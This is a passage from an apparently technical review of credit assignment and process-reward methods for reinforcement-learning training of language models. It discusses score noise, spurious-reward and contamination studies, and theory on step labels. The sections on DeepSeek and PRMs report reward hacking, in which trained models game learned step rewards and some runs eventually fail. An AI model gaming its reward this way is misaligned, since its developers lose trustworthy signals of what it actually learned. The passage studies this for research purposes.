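The choice of problems affects scores. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between years, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. When two models take the same exam, part of this error cancels because a hard exam lowers both scores. But the exam may still contain more of the kinds of problems that one model is better at.

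*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Independent attempts at 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst seeds. Even 5 points is larger than most gains from finer credit.

### Training runs and checkpoints

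Two training runs of the same method produce different models. Sampling 64 attempts per problem measures each model's score more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose each method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

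Picking the best checkpoint by its test score biases the reported score upward. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested once on the AIME exam above, the best score will be about 8 points higher than the average. PURE's benchmark average has this bias because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints. Using the same selection rule for both methods removes some of the bias from the comparison, but the rule still favors the method with noisier scores. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on separate problems, or by setting the length of the run in advance and reporting its last checkpoint, which also reveals any late collapse.

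### How many papers meet these standards

Zhang read 42 papers on credit assignment in full and recorded what they report:

| Evidence | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with credit for the whole response or episode | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 (another 21 in part) |
| Ablation of the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| Added cost in numbers | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
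| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. At least 29 papers therefore report an ablation without repeated training, which makes small differences between the ablation's rows hard to interpret. Zhang did not choose the 42 papers at random, so these proportions may not hold in the wider literature. A method may work even if its paper omits an item.

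### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Even a large gain over the starting model may owe little to the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. For the wrong-answer reward, they took problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded responses that gave that answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500 and gained the following number of points:

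| What earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with the useless rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the reward for right answers did clearly better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

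Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behavior the model already had before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

A coin-toss reward carries no information about which habit is better, so something else must favour the common one. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that PPO's clipping does this. Clipping limits how much the probability of an improbable token can increase, but with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at probability 0.90 can rise to 1 because its upper limit would be $1.2 \times 0.90 = 1.08$. Random updates could then reinforce what the model already tends to write.

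This matters for several results on finer credit, because the main experiments with PURE and P2T also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their comparisons with outcome-only training are more informative than their gains over the untrained model, but a new reward could still do better by reinforcing a useful habit faster. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running a control with useless rewards. For a step-level method, that control could use random step scores.

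### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation, which is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
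| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems. It could hardly have done this by reasoning, since the missing text often contains the question.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewards for right answers brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains from useless rewards on MATH500 come from recalling memorised answers. The new problems avoid memorised answers, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

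Contamination of the training data with test problems raises the scores of both methods in a comparison, and it can create a false difference between them if one method gets the model to recall memorised answers more often. A lead on problems written after the model's training data was collected is therefore better evidence, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and so can confirm only large leads.

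### Disputes over the cause

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as full explanations. They prove a bound on clipping's effect and argue that the effect is too small for the model to learn anything from it. Clipping makes the policy's output less varied, but that alone did not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the earlier results. Their tests rely mainly on MATH500, though Llama's low completion rate makes memorisation less likely to explain its gains.

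Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the algorithm more. In a test with two equally good actions, GRPO came to favour the one that was more likely at the start, whereas REINFORCE showed no such bias. Chen and colleagues report that in Oertell, Zhan and colleagues' language-model experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

The starting checkpoint seems to matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to checkpoints from different stages of a model's earlier training. The earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, while some from the middle of that training reached high accuracy with random rewards. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also warns that almost any reward can look useful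 on a benchmark older than the model.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts early in developing DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to judge as correct or incorrect, and a learned process reward leads to reward hacking and needs retraining.

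Later work has only partly answered the first objection. SPO and PRPO place boundaries where the policy is uncertain, StepWiser trains the policy to mark its own steps, and an agent's turns are natural units. It is still unclear how to divide a long private chain of thought, where one idea may span many short paragraphs and the model may later abandon it.

Step-level judging has improved most in mathematics. Judge models that write out their reasoning and PRMs trained on filtered labels both locate errors far better than the early PRMs trained on labels from continuations. DeepSeek later trained a verifier for proofs, but its reward applies to the whole proof. There is much less evidence of improvement in subjects where people disagree about what counts as a correct step.

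Reward hacking remains the strongest objection. Using the lowest step score, clipping the scores or rewarding only the good prefix prevents particular kinds of hacking, but all of Cheng and colleagues' runs without known answers eventually failed. PRIME makes retraining the reward model easier because it needs only outcome labels. These experiments used models of up to about 8 billion parameters, often for a few hundred steps, while *DeepSeek-R1* describes training that may last thousands of steps. Reward hacking that didn't appear in the shorter runs may still appear in longer ones.

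### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step labels need not reduce the amount of data required by much. They start with a fixed set of responses for which only the total reward is known. Their method looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)\in D}\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Bigr)^2$$

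Here $D$ is the dataset, $\tau$ a response of $H$ steps, $R$ its total reward, and $\mathcal R$ a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The fitted step rewards can then replace human labels in an algorithm that needs process rewards. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted function. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

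$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}}, \qquad C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

where $d$ is the probability of reaching a state and taking an action there. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large if the policy often makes moves that are rare in the data. Learning from process rewards depends on the same coefficient, so total rewards are at most worse by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The bound covers a policy's expected total, so individual step rewards may still be wrong.

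Coverage depends heavily on how the state is defined. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the data come from random choices, and the best policy always picks the right option. If the state is only the step number, the best policy makes each right move twice as often as the data do, so $C = 2$. But a language model's state is the entire text so far, so the last state identifies the whole response and $C = 2^{20}$, about a million. The bound still applies equally to both kinds of reward, but it guarantees little for either unless the dataset is enormous.

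This does not contradict VPPO's theorem that prefix rewards speed up learning exponentially. Jia and colleagues assume a fixed dataset, whereas VPPO's policy writes new responses as it learns, and prefix rewards speed up learning by improving that data.

For training with a verifier or sampled continuations, Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. Using the policy's value after each step, $Q$, as the reward can make a worse policy optimal. This result agrees with the theory of potential-based shaping, but it doesn't establish how quickly a particular algorithm will learn. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.
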